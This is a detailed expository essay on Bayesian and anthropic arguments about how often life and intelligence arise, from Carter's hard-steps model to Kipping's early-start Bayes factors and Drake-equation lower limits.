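### Lower bounds from existence alone

Balbi and Lingam leave out the timing and consider only the fact that life exists. The likelihood is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of life per site and N is the number of habitable worlds in the Galaxy. They combine it with three priors for p: uniform for an optimist, log-uniform for an agnostic, and proportional to 1/p² for a pessimist. All three allow values down to 10^-15. The table gives the value that p exceeds with 95% probability.

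| Evidence | Optimist | Agnostic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 5.4 × 10^-15 | 1.0 × 10^-15 |
| Life exists, 10 habitable worlds | 0.11 | 0.015 | 5.1 × 10^-15 |
| Life exists, 10,000 habitable worlds | 0.049 | 5.5 × 10^-5 | 3.6 × 10^-15 |
| Life exists, 10 million habitable worlds | 0.049 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-15 |

The optimist and the pessimist barely change their minds. The agnostic learns a good deal, since with 10 million habitable worlds the lower bound on p rises by more than seven orders of magnitude. But this only makes p large enough for the Galaxy to have about one living world, which we already knew it had. The bound also gets weaker as the number of habitable worlds rises, because a smaller p is then enough to produce one living world. Balbi and Lingam point out that if the Rare Earth hypothesis is right and planets as suitable as Earth are very scarce,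 life may be quite likely to begin on the few that exist.

The bound depends on counting only worlds in the Milky Way. Observers could have arisen in any galaxy, and if we count all the habitable worlds in the observable universe, a far smaller p would be enough. Lingam, Nichols and Balbi (2024), in *A Bayesian Analysis of the Probability of the Origin of Life*, instead count possible sites within Earth. For an agnostic prior, they link the chance of life per site to the number of these sites. They also found that what we can infer from life on Earth depends critically on the prior.

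*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* applies similar reasoning to civilisations that can communicate across space. If the expected number of them in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−n). This chance is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so the paper excludes such values with 95% confidence. Scaling by the number of stars gives a lower limit of 8 × 10^-13 for the Galaxy. With an expected number that low, the Galaxy would have been almost certain to have none.

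The paper also calculates a 97.6% probability that n is above 1 for the observable universe, up from 74% before it applied the limit. Such a high probability from one case depends heavily on the prior, which covers more than 100 factors of ten. The limit removes all values below 0.051, so the only pessimistic values left are those between 0.051 and 1, and so wide a prior puts very little probability there.

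### The old-evidence objection

Whitmire challenged Carter's argument itself in *Abiogenesis* (2022) and developed the challenge in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025). Suppose a coin has landed heads three times. The tosses are evidence about whether the coin is fair, even though we already know the result and so, in a sense, its probability is now 1 either way. To use that evidence, we ask how probable three heads were before anyone tossed the coin. Whitmire thinks we should treat life on Earth the same way and ask how likely it was, before life began here, that it would.

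Whitmire compares an "easy" case, in which life typically takes much less time to begin than a planet stays habitable, with a "hard" case, in which it takes much longer. The two times depend on different physics, so they are unlikely to be similar. As an illustration, Whitmire notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of one year. The chance of life on Earth was then close to 1 in the easy case and less than 1/10 in the hard case. Life's existence on Earth therefore favors the easy case by a Bayes factor of more than 10, and with equal priors the probability of the easy case is above 0.91.

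The obvious reply is that Carter's likelihoods equal 1 because of selection, not because the evidence is old. Nobody could have seen an Earth without life, whereas someone would have been there to see the coin land tails. Moving the calculation back to a time before life doesn't help, because we still pick out Earth with hindsight, as the planet where observers later appeared. Spiegel and Turner's method shows that the selection argument doesn't make all old evidence worthless. Life's early start is also old evidence, yet they give it a likelihood of 1/15 if life is rare.

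Whitmire's closest analogy is a person's own conception. Suppose the chance of conceiving in a year is 0.85 without contraception and 0.01 with it, and that half of all couples use it. Your existence then makes it about 99% probable that your parents did not use contraception. This inference is correct because couples differ and most children have parents who were not using contraception, but the dispute about life concerns a single rate for all Earth-like planets.

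Whitmire also gives a version in which conception is either easy for everyone or hard for everyone. The answer then depends on whether the evidence is that you in particular exist or only that somebody does. The Self-Indication Assumption and the Self-Sampling Assumption lead to different answers in cases like this.

If one's own existence counts in full, the likelihood is proportional to p. Multiplying that by a log-uniform prior gives a uniform posterior, and so a 99.9% probability that life begins on more than 1 in 1,000 suitable sites. Brewer and colleagues think this is far too much to infer from one's own existence. Their own method, Full Indexical Conditioning, gives the nearly flat likelihood that Carter would expect.

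### What a prior is worth

A critic can accept all of this arithmetic and still object that it achieves very little, because the answer depends on the prior and nobody has good reasons for any of these priors. The log-uniform prior is neutral about scale, but someone still has to choose its limits. Moving the lower limit from 10^-3 to 10^-22 raised the posterior probability of a rate below 1 from 9% to 38%. Norton's complaint about probabilities "plucked from the air" seems to apply here.

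People may also mistake an assumed range for a result. Anslow, McDonald and colleagues (2026) write in *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth* that Bayesian analyses "support" a rate between 10^-3 and 10^3 per billion years. Spiegel and Turner chose the same two numbers, for illustration, as the limits of the prior in their main example. The evidence from Earth cannot establish the lower limit, because the likelihood is flat there. This does little harm here, because a lower rate would only strengthen the paper's conclusion that comets were unlikely to have started life.

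Defenders of Carter's view can reply that it does not depend on any particular posterior, because its main claim is about the likelihood, which can be calculated without a prior. With the optimistic dates, life's early start multiplies the odds on common life by at most 15. That can move someone from even odds to 15 to one in favour, but someone who began at a million to one against should still be at about 67,000 to one against. Both have used the evidence correctly, and neither can cite life on Earth to show that the other is wrong. Anyone confident that life is common or rare must have some other reason.

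This reply seems right, but it leaves the original question unanswered. A good reason for a prior would have to come from knowledge of how life begins, and *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2026) still describes finding the physical principles behind life's origin as "a grand challenge".

The likelihood also depends on assumptions, including that life arises at a constant rate that is the same on every Earth-like planet. Spiegel and Turner argue that more realistic assumptions would weaken the evidence. If the rate varies between planets, observers will tend to find themselves on planets where it is unusually high, so an early start on their own planet will be weaker evidence about the average rate. If intelligence becomes more likely the longer life has existed, observers will also tend to find that life began early on their planet, even if life rarely begins at all.

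An earlier date for the origin of life could make the evidence stronger. The maximum Bayes factor is the length of the window divided by the time life took to appear, so halving that time doubles the maximum. But the gain also depends on the prior. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, found that an earlier date can add almost no information if life appeared much sooner than expected even at the highest rate the prior allows. Halving the time then roughly halves the likelihood of every allowed rate, so the odds between them barely change.

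## The view that Earth is typical and life is common

Many astronomers expect life to be common, based on the same single case. Some argue that Earth is an ordinary planet, so what happened here should happen elsewhere. Others argue that life's early appearance on Earth is better evidence that life is common than Spiegel and Turner thought.

### Assuming that we are average

The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner brought the principle of mediocrity into the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in the early 1960s. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973), he called it "megalomania" to assume that we are the only intelligent beings in the universe. "Nothing is unique," he wrote, "and most probably we are about average".

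He also gave the principle a statistical form. A sample of one provides an estimate of the average but not of the error, which requires at least two values. Assuming that we are average is therefore the best guess, but nobody can tell how far off it is.

In the seventeenth century, for example, Huygens, Newton and others estimated the distance to Sirius by assuming that it was as luminous as the Sun. Sirius is about 25 times as luminous, so the assumption puts it at about a fifth of its true distance. This was a useful first estimate, but nobody could tell how good it was until astronomers had measured other stars.

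Von Hoerner applied the argument to planets before anyone had detected one around another star. He reasoned that because the Sun has planets, most stars probably do too. He noticed the selection effect, since nobody could have asked the question in a place without planets. He also had other reasons, including the theory that planets form from the same cloud of gas as their star. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets, so he was right. But the theory supported his conclusion much better than the sample of one did, and there is no comparable theory for the origin of life.

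For civilisations, von Hoerner had to rely on the mediocrity assumption, which is that Earth is typical. He estimated that 1% of stars have a habitable planet, which gives about 2 billion such planets in the Galaxy. If each produces a technological civilisation that lasts 100,000 of the 5 billion years available, there are 40,000 civilisations at any one time. He called the 100,000 years a free guess. Astronomy's *How many extraterrestrial civilizations could be trying to communicate with us right now?* describes a stricter version of the mediocrity assumption, later used by Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice. They assume that intelligent life emerges on every suitable planet when it is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old, because it took roughly that long on Earth.

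The principle can give opposite answers depending on what we take to be average. In Gearhart's interview with him, *von Hoerner on SETI*, von Hoerner generalised first from our present and then from our probable future. Our present suggests that there are many civilisations like ours. But he also thought that we would probably spread to other planetary systems if we did not destroy ourselves. If that is typical too, someone should have colonised the whole Galaxy, including Earth, long ago. Nobody has, which suggests that we are alone. He considered whether civilisations always destroy themselves or stagnate, but found it hard to believe that there would be no exceptions among a billion cases.

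We also know that Earth is not average in every way. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) notes that at least 75% of the Milky Way's stars are red dwarfs, while only about 7% belong to the Sun's class. It quotes the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, who argues that our being near a star, and not in the void between galaxies, is inconsistent with "'perfect' mediocrity". A supporter can reply that the principle only covers features we know nothing about. But then our ignorance is the only reason to treat the frequency of life as average, and we don't know the distribution whose average we need.

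In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), the biologist Mayr and the astronomer Sagan agreed that life is probably common but disagreed about intelligence. Sagan used history to defend the view that Earth is typical. He said that denying intelligence elsewhere reminded him of earlier beliefs that humans were at the centre of the universe or different in kind from other animals, all of which had turned out to be wrong. This record is a good reason to distrust arguments that flatter us. It is weaker evidence about how common life is, because scientists overturned each of those beliefs by observing something, such as the motions of the planets, and they have not yet made the corresponding observation for life.

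Sagan also argued that because life arose on Earth soon after the heavy bombardment by asteroids and comets ended, its origin must be highly probable: "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!" He admitted that this was little more than extrapolation from one example, but thought it was the best anyone could do with the data.

### The lottery of life

In *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common ...?*, Lineweaver and Davis (2002) turned Sagan's timing argument into the calculation that Brewer later criticised. They accept that we can learn little about how common life is from its existence on Earth, but they think we can learn more from how quickly it appeared, and they use a lottery analogy to explain why.

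Suppose that a gambler buys one ticket a day and has an unknown chance q of winning each time. We choose a gambler at random from a group who all won within 12 days, and learn that this one won within the first three. If q is tiny, a win is equally likely to come on any of the 12 days, so the chance of such an early win is 1/4. If q is close to 1, nearly everyone in the group won early. In general the likelihood is:

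[1 − (1 − q)^3] / [1 − (1 − q)^12]

With a uniform prior, this gives a 95% probability that q is above 0.12.

Earth is like this gambler. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began, so the group contains only winners. A "day" in the lottery corresponds to the longest time that life could have taken to begin here, which Lineweaver and Davis put at 600 million years (Brewer's reconstruction used 200 million), and q is the chance of life beginning in that time. If q is 0.30, then 93% of planets like Earth have life by Earth's present age, and on 32% of those it began within the first 600 million years. If q is 0.03, the figures are 20% and 14%. A single early start therefore favours the higher value by a factor of 32/14, or about 2.3.

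The result also depends on how late life could have begun and still have led to observers. Lineweaver and Davis wanted to assume as little as possible about this, so for their main result they allowed just two "days". The likelihood is then:

q / [1 − (1 − q)^2] = 1 / (2 − q)

With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that q is above 0.068, in which case the chance of life beginning within two days, 1 − (1 − q)^2, is above 0.13. Among planets with the same chance of producing life as Earth, 13% is therefore a lower bound on the fraction that have done so by the time they are about a billion years old. The estimate does not cover how many such planets there are, and Lineweaver and Davis point out that life may not be common even if they are right.

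The likelihood 1/(2 − q) only varies between 1/2 and 1, so the evidence can favor one value of q over another by at most a factor of two. That is very weak support for such a confident conclusion. As Brewer found, most of the confidence comes from the uniform prior. Before any evidence, this prior already gives a 95% probability that q is above 0.05, which would mean that more than 9.75% of these planets produce life within two days. Life's early start only raised that bound from about 10% to 13%.

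Lineweaver and Davis argue in *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?* that life did not have to begin quickly for observers to exist. If it had begun later, they say, we would have evolved later and found ourselves on an older Earth. This holds only if Earth would still have been habitable by then. The Sun is growing brighter, and by a widely used estimate, the biosphere will last about 0.9 billion more years. If evolution always took as long as it did here, life could have started at most about 0.9 billion years later than it did and still produced observers.

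Their longer paper lists other reasons an early start might have been necessary. The impacts that sterilised the young Earth may also have created chemical conditions that life needed, in which case life would begin early or not at all. Or life may depend so delicately on Earth's initial chemistry that the only planets with the same q are near copies of Earth. The physicist Victor Flambaum rejected the whole inference in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth ..."*. He argued that the chance of life starting could be arbitrarily small, and that its early start fits a history in which about ten crucial steps had to follow before humans appeared.

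### Two unknown rates

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long observers take to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated this as a second unknown, using one rate for the origin of life and another for the evolution of intelligence once life exists. Kipping defines intelligence roughly as whatever is needed to do this kind of calculation, including the ability to date early fossils and predict how long the planet will stay habitable.

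Both events have to fit into T, the period for which Earth can support such beings. Kipping starts this period 4.404 billion years ago, when zircon crystals show that there was liquid water, and ends it 0.9 billion years from now, so T is 5.304 billion years. Let t be the time from the start of the period to the earliest evidence of life. Kipping compares two hypotheses, one in which life starts quickly and one in which it starts slowly. Intelligence evolves slowly in both.

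Suppose that the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence are both so slow that neither would usually happen within T. On the rare planets where both do, every pair of waiting times that fits into T is equally likely. If we plot the wait for life against the wait for intelligence, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The evidence restricts the wait for life to less than t, and the wait for intelligence to a range of length t, because we know when intelligence appeared but not exactly when life did. These limits form a square of area t² inside the triangle, so the likelihood is 2t²/T².

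Now suppose that life begins almost at once and only intelligence is slow. The wait for intelligence is then equally likely to have any length up to T, and the chance that it falls in the observed range is t/T. Dividing the two likelihoods gives the Bayes factor in favour of fast life:

(t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T/(2t)

The 2 comes from the selection effect. Life that starts early leaves more time for intelligence, so even if life is rare, early starts are about twice as common among planets with observers as they would otherwise be. (The formula changes slightly if t is more than 0.9 billion years.)

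Kipping calls the result a minimum because it assumes that intelligence evolves slowly. If intelligence evolves faster, an early start for life was less necessary, and the factor is higher. The minimum is 2.8 if the earliest evidence of life is fossils from 3.465 billion years ago, and 8.7 if it is disputed traces of carbon from 4.1 billion years ago. If the oldest evidence of life had been less than 680 million years old, the calculation would have favoured a slow origin.

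For intelligence, the evidence weakly favors the opposite view, that it would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were repeated. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear here, which rules out a very high rate. Kipping therefore compared a low rate with an average over all possible rates, and found factors between 1.4 and 1.6, or odds of roughly 3 to 2 in favor of the low rate. Unlike the minimum for life, these figures depend on a prior for the rates, although the two priors Kipping tried gave similar results.

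### The last common ancestor

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, repeated the calculation with a new date from *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact*, which estimated that the ancestor of all known life lived 4.2 billion years ago. The estimate relies on genes that had duplicated before that time. Later lineages inherited both copies, and the differences that have built up between them act as a clock, which the researchers calibrated with fossils and isotope records. The common ancestor was not the first living thing, so life must be at least slightly older.

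| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | T/(2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil stromatolites in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon isotopes in a zircon | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13.0 |

On the scale that Kipping uses, a factor above 10 is "strong evidence", and 13 is the first result to pass that threshold. Changing T makes little difference. A newer estimate gives the biosphere 1.8 billion more years, which raises the factor to 15.2, and no possible value of T brings it below 11.3. Kipping also considered an earlier civilisation that left no trace. The minimum would be 10.4 if that civilisation had existed 350 million years ago, and 10.0 if it had existed 535 million years ago, at the start of complex animal life.

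Life might also have started on Mars and travelled here. Mars could have had oceans slightly earlier than Earth, which would have given life longer to begin and lowers the factor to between 9.0 and 10.5. Kipping thinks an origin outside the solar system is implausible. An interstellar object hits Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all such objects would have to carry life for one to have delivered it in time.

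The date of the common ancestor matters much more than any of these changes. Its 95% interval runs from 4.09 billion years ago, where T/(2t) is 8.4, to 4.33 billion years ago, where it is 36. Kipping warns that this estimate is recent and that further study may overturn it. Without it, the factor returns to 8.7 if the carbon is biological and to 3.8 if it isn't. A factor of 10 isn't a sharp boundary, so the change from 8.7 to 13 is modest.

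Kipping also cautions that the result applies only to planets like Earth, which may be extremely rare. If they are, life could begin quickly on every one of them and still be scarce in the Galaxy.

### How much the prior still matters

Kipping wrote in 2020 that people with very different priors for the two rates would agree on the Bayes factor. This is correct because the calculation compares extremes. All sufficiently slow rates have the same likelihood, and so do all sufficiently fast ones, so the Bayes factor doesn't depend on how anyone distributes probability within either group. The final odds also depend on how they divide probability between the groups, and as Kipping notes, these odds equal the Bayes factor only if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand.

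A reader who gives fast life a prior probability of one in 14 will be at even odds after a Bayes factor of 13, and one who starts at one in 100 will end at about 12%. These prior odds depend on the same choices that caused trouble for Spiegel and Turner. For example, a log-uniform prior for the number of origins per billion years might have an upper limit of 1,000, with rates above 1 counted as fast and the rest as slow. If the lower limit is 10^-22, the prior spans three factors of ten on the fast side and 22 on the slow side. Multiplying these odds of 3 to 22 by 13 gives 39 to 22, or a probability of about 64% for fast life. If the lower limit is 10^-100, the same evidence leaves that probability at only 28%.

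As in Spiegel and Turner's model, the likelihood does not count against extremely improbable origins any more than against moderately improbable ones. Whether life begins on one Earth in 1,000 or one in 10^30, about one in 13 of the Earths with observers would have life as early as ours did. We would be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so", as *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* puts it.

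Equal prior odds are harder to defend. Kipping supports them with a prior on f, the fraction of repeats of Earth's history in which life would begin. This prior is symmetrical around one half and puts extra weight near 0 and 1, on the grounds that the laws of nature are unlikely to make life begin on about half of such planets. It gives a probability of (2/π) arcsin(√x) that f is below x, which is 2% for x = 1/1,000 and two in a million for x = 10^-11. Although the prior is symmetrical, it gives very little probability to life being very rare, so someone who thinks that life needed an extremely unlikely combination of large molecules has little reason to accept it.

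Comparing only the extremes also leaves out moderate rates. If life takes a billion years to begin on average, it will still begin on 99.5% of planets that stay habitable for 5.3 billion years. In Kipping's model, with slow intelligence and the new date, the evidence favours this rate over very slow ones by a factor of only about 3. So the evidence that life usually begins on planets like Earth could be much weaker than 13 to 1, depending on how quickly we think it would begin.

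### Earth before it had life

Whitmire's old-evidence argument treats Earth before life as a typical lifeless Earth-like planet, so that what happened here is evidence about the others. The argument does not rely on timing. Whitmire agrees with Spiegel and Turner that life's early start cannot by itself show that life begins easily, since it would have had to start early here anyway.

The selection-effect objection is that we pick Earth out of that class with hindsight. One of Whitmire's own examples helps show why this matters. An urn is equally likely to contain 10 marbles, numbered 1 to 10, or a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone draws a marble at random and gets number 7. The chance of this was one in 10 if the urn held 10 marbles and one in a million if it held a million, so the urn almost certainly holds 10. Whitmire rightly says that it would be absurd to ignore this difference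 in odds because the draw has already happened.

But suppose the person searches the urn until number 7 turns up. Both sets contain a 7, so finding it is no evidence about which set is in the urn. A follower of Carter thinks observers find a living planet in this second way.

Whitmire answers that the likelihoods belong to a time when there were no observers, so the selection effect disappears. He adds that our existence can be evidence. It shows, for example, that no asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, even though we would not be here to notice if one had. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that our existence can never be evidence. It is less effective against Carter, because our existence rules out such an asteroid but is compatible with life being rare, as long as there are enough planets.

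The remaining disagreement is over which fact to treat as the evidence. One is that this particular planet came to have life, which was improbable if life is rare. The other is only that some planet did, which may have been close to certain whether life is rare or common.

### A lower limit on civilisations

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (March 2026) relies on Whitmire's argument for its lower limit of 0.051 civilisations in the observable universe. It points out that the Drake equation doesn't exclude humanity, so its predicted total should include us. The actual total is at least one, so a model that predicts far less than one fits badly.

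The paper then asks how likely a second civilisation is, given that there is at least one. If n is the expected number and the civilisations arise independently, the answer is:

[1 − (1 + n) exp(−n)] / [1 − exp(−n)]

| Expected number, n | Chance of at least one | Chance of another, given one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |

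The paper takes n = 1 as a conservative estimate, because we have observed one civilisation, and reports a 42% chance of others. This repeats von Hoerner's estimate from a sample of one and has the same weakness, because a single case gives no measure of the error. At the paper's lower limit, the chance is only 2.5%. The limit also makes less difference within the Galaxy than in the observable universe. It lowers the share of the paper's models that predict fewer than one civilisation in the Galaxy only from 48% to 32%.

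The selection effect also matters when choosing how large a region to count civilisations in. The paper bases its limit on the whole observable universe rather than the Galaxy, because civilisations could have arisen around stars anywhere, and describes this as the most cautious choice. It also acknowledges that its results depend on treating humanity as informative, which philosophers and statisticians dispute. But space may continue far beyond what we can see. If it contains a million regions the size of the observable universe, and the expected number of civilisations in each is 0.00001, there should be about ten civilisations in all. Each would probably be alone in its region, and would be wrong to conclude from its own existence that 0.00001 was too low. On this reasoning, the limit of 0.051 applies to the universe as a whole, whose size is unknown.

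## The view that intelligence is rare

Even if life began quickly on every Earth-like planet, it might hardly ever lead to intelligence. Kipping found odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve if Earth's history were repeated. In 1983, Carter had drawn a far stronger conclusion from similar evidence about timing.

### A coincidence of timescales

Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Carter thought it odd that these times are so close. The Sun lasts so long because gravity is weak, whereas evolution is slow because living things are complicated. Either process could easily have taken thousands of times longer than the other.

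Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if planets like Earth stayed habitable for ever. If this average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, intelligence should have appeared while Earth was young, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay. If it were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, that would be a coincidence, because the two quantities are unrelated, so Carter would take this possibility seriously only if the alternatives failed.

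That leaves an average much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. Observers could exist only on the few planets where it evolved in time, and even there it would seldom evolve while most of the habitable period remained. They should therefore expect much of that period to have passed, as it has for us. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably very rare, even if planets like Earth are common.

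The timing is much stronger evidence against fast evolution than against moderately slow evolution. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for 5.4 billion years, that intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion, and that it evolved through a single random event with a constant rate. A very long average wait fits the date about 600 times as well as an average of 500 million years, and 15 times as well as an average of a billion. But it fits only three times as well as an average of 2 billion years. With that average, 93% of such planets would produce intelligence while still habitable. Carter's case against the middle possibility therefore depends mostly on the prior judgement that such a coincidence is unlikely.

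### Equal intervals for unequal steps

Carter explained the long wait by supposing that intelligence requires one or more hard steps. A step is hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. Easy steps hardly affect the result, because they will almost certainly happen in time. Carter counted eyes as an easy step, since even a crude light detector is useful nearly everywhere.

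Suppose that n hard steps must happen in a fixed order within a span T. Once a step becomes possible, it happens at a constant rate, λ₁ for the first step, λ₂ for the second, and so on. The probability density for a particular set of waits t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is:

λ₁ exp(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂ exp(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙ exp(−λₙtₙ)

For very hard steps, each rate multiplied by T is far below 1, so every exponential is close to 1 for any wait that fits into the span. The density is then roughly:

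λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

The waits have dropped out of the formula, so when the whole series succeeds, every way of dividing T into n waits and a remainder is equally likely. The rates affect only how often the series succeeds. The n waits and the remainder are interchangeable and add up to T, so each averages T/(n + 1), however hard the individual steps are. With two steps, the possible waits form the triangle in Kipping's calculation.

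In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson illustrates the result with a person who has one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial.

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
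| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

All five locks open within the hour only about once in 10,000 attempts. In the successful attempts, the five-dial lock takes no longer on average than the four-dial lock, although it is ten times as hard. The same would be true of evolution, so the time a hard step took on Earth does not indicate how hard it was.

The overall chance of success is λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!, which can be tiny even if no single step is extremely unlikely. Carter estimated that ten steps with an expected total time 100 times the available span would have a chance below 10^-20. A single step could make success just as unlikely if it were hard enough. The argument also works without separate steps. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* suggests that early accidents might set life on a nearly fixed course. If few courses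 lead to intelligence within 10 billion years and far fewer within one billion, intelligence will usually appear late even without barriers along the way.

### Counting the steps

The interval after the last step is the time that remains once intelligence has evolved. If a time e has passed and a time r remains, then T is e + r. Setting r equal to T/(n + 1) gives a simple estimate of the number of steps:

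n = e/r

In 1983, Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about as long as it had been habitable already, and concluded that there could be only one or two hard steps. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as candidates. He had expected many more steps, and noted that there could be more if Earth became uninhabitable sooner than astronomers thought.

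Climate models now suggest that it will. As the Sun brightens, rock weathering is expected to remove carbon dioxide from the air until land plants starve. James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated in 1982 that this was only 100 million years away, but most later studies put it at around a billion. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) uses newer evidence that weathering depends less on temperature than previously thought. In many of its models, carbon dioxide stops falling before the plants starve, and heat kills them instead, up to 1.86 billion years from now. The table takes e to be 4.4 billion years.

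| Time remaining (billion years) | Basis | Estimated number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Sun's remaining hydrogen | 0.9 |
| 1.86 | Longest estimate by Graham and colleagues | 2.4 |
| 1 | Typical earlier plant model | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | Shortest estimate by Graham and colleagues | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | Lovelock and Whitfield | 44 |

Assuming Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, Carter revised the number to between four and eight. The best fit to the fossil record was five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars. The six steps are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, animals and civilisation.

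These estimates are very rough, because the time remaining is a single draw from a wide distribution. If a billion years remain, five hard steps fit this only 2.2 times as well as one step, and only 1.7 times as well as twelve. The estimates also assume that hard steps exist.

### Four transitions and their priors

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, chose four transitions and estimated how long each would take on average. The transitions were the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. In the main version, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the transitions came 3.8, 1.8, 1.2 and 0 billion years ago, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years.

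They calculated the probability of the observed waits for each set of average transition times, then divided it by the probability that all the transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable. As in Spiegel and Turner's model, this correction for the selection effect means the evidence cannot rule out even extremely slow transitions.

The prior for each average time was log-uniform from 10^-14 billion years, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, to 10^10 billion years. The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing the series, before and after taking the fossil evidence into account.

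| Transitions included | Chance above 1% | Chance above 10^-12 | Chance above 10^-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.22% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| All four | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

A 10^-24 chance of a civilisation arising per planet would make another one in the observable universe unlikely. With all four transitions, there is an 89% probability that the chance is lower than that.

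The evidence contributes to this result by ruling out fast transitions, but the prior largely determines how the remaining probability is divided among slower ones. Adding transitions also lowers the prior probability of success, as the first column shows.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how far they would have to lower the upper limit on average waits to change the conclusion. With three transitions, they would have to cap the average waits at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is above one in ten. They consider such a limit unreasonably strict, because a transition might require a rare combination of many parts. For example, a protein chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, and a random search for the right one would never finish. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because evolution has selected chains that fold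 easily, but the first living things had no such history. This is a good reason to include very long waits in the prior, but it does not show that they deserve as much weight as a log-uniform prior gives them.

The calculation also treats our existence as uninformative. If it instead used the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, it would almost rule out the very slow rates.

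### Windows that opened late

Carter dismissed fast evolution because he could think of no reason for a long delay. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that the delay occurred because Earth's environment was, for most of its history, unsuitable for humans and for some of the organisms that had to come before them. Each transition may have been likely once conditions allowed it.

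Oxygen is their main example. Early Earth's atmosphere had almost none, and the level rose in stages after microbes began releasing it by photosynthesis. The table gives minimum oxygen requirements as a percentage of today's level.

| Development | Oxygen required | When Earth had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
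| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | About 88% | At about the same time |

On these figures, people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Earlier transitions may also have had to wait, with life starting only after sterilising impacts ended and photosynthetic bacteria evolving only after the seas cooled. Mills and colleagues think that oxygen may have been bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis began. They acknowledge that if its rise was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, but these would be geological. In 2007, Carter preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as a result of one of the biological steps.

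Earlier papers raised similar objections. *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* argues that the match between the timescales does not necessarily make civilisations rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues link this objection to the ozone layer, which protects life on land and whose formation time may depend on the star. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević reject the assumption that conditions for evolution stay the same and propose that Galaxy-wide processes helped regulate evolution.

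Mills and colleagues also have to explain why each proposed hard step seems to have happened only once. They suggest that other lineages may have taken the same steps and then died out. About 100 million years ago, for instance, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium that became part of its cell. The ancestor of plants and most algae had done something similar over a billion years ago, and biologists had long regarded that event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised it as a second case.

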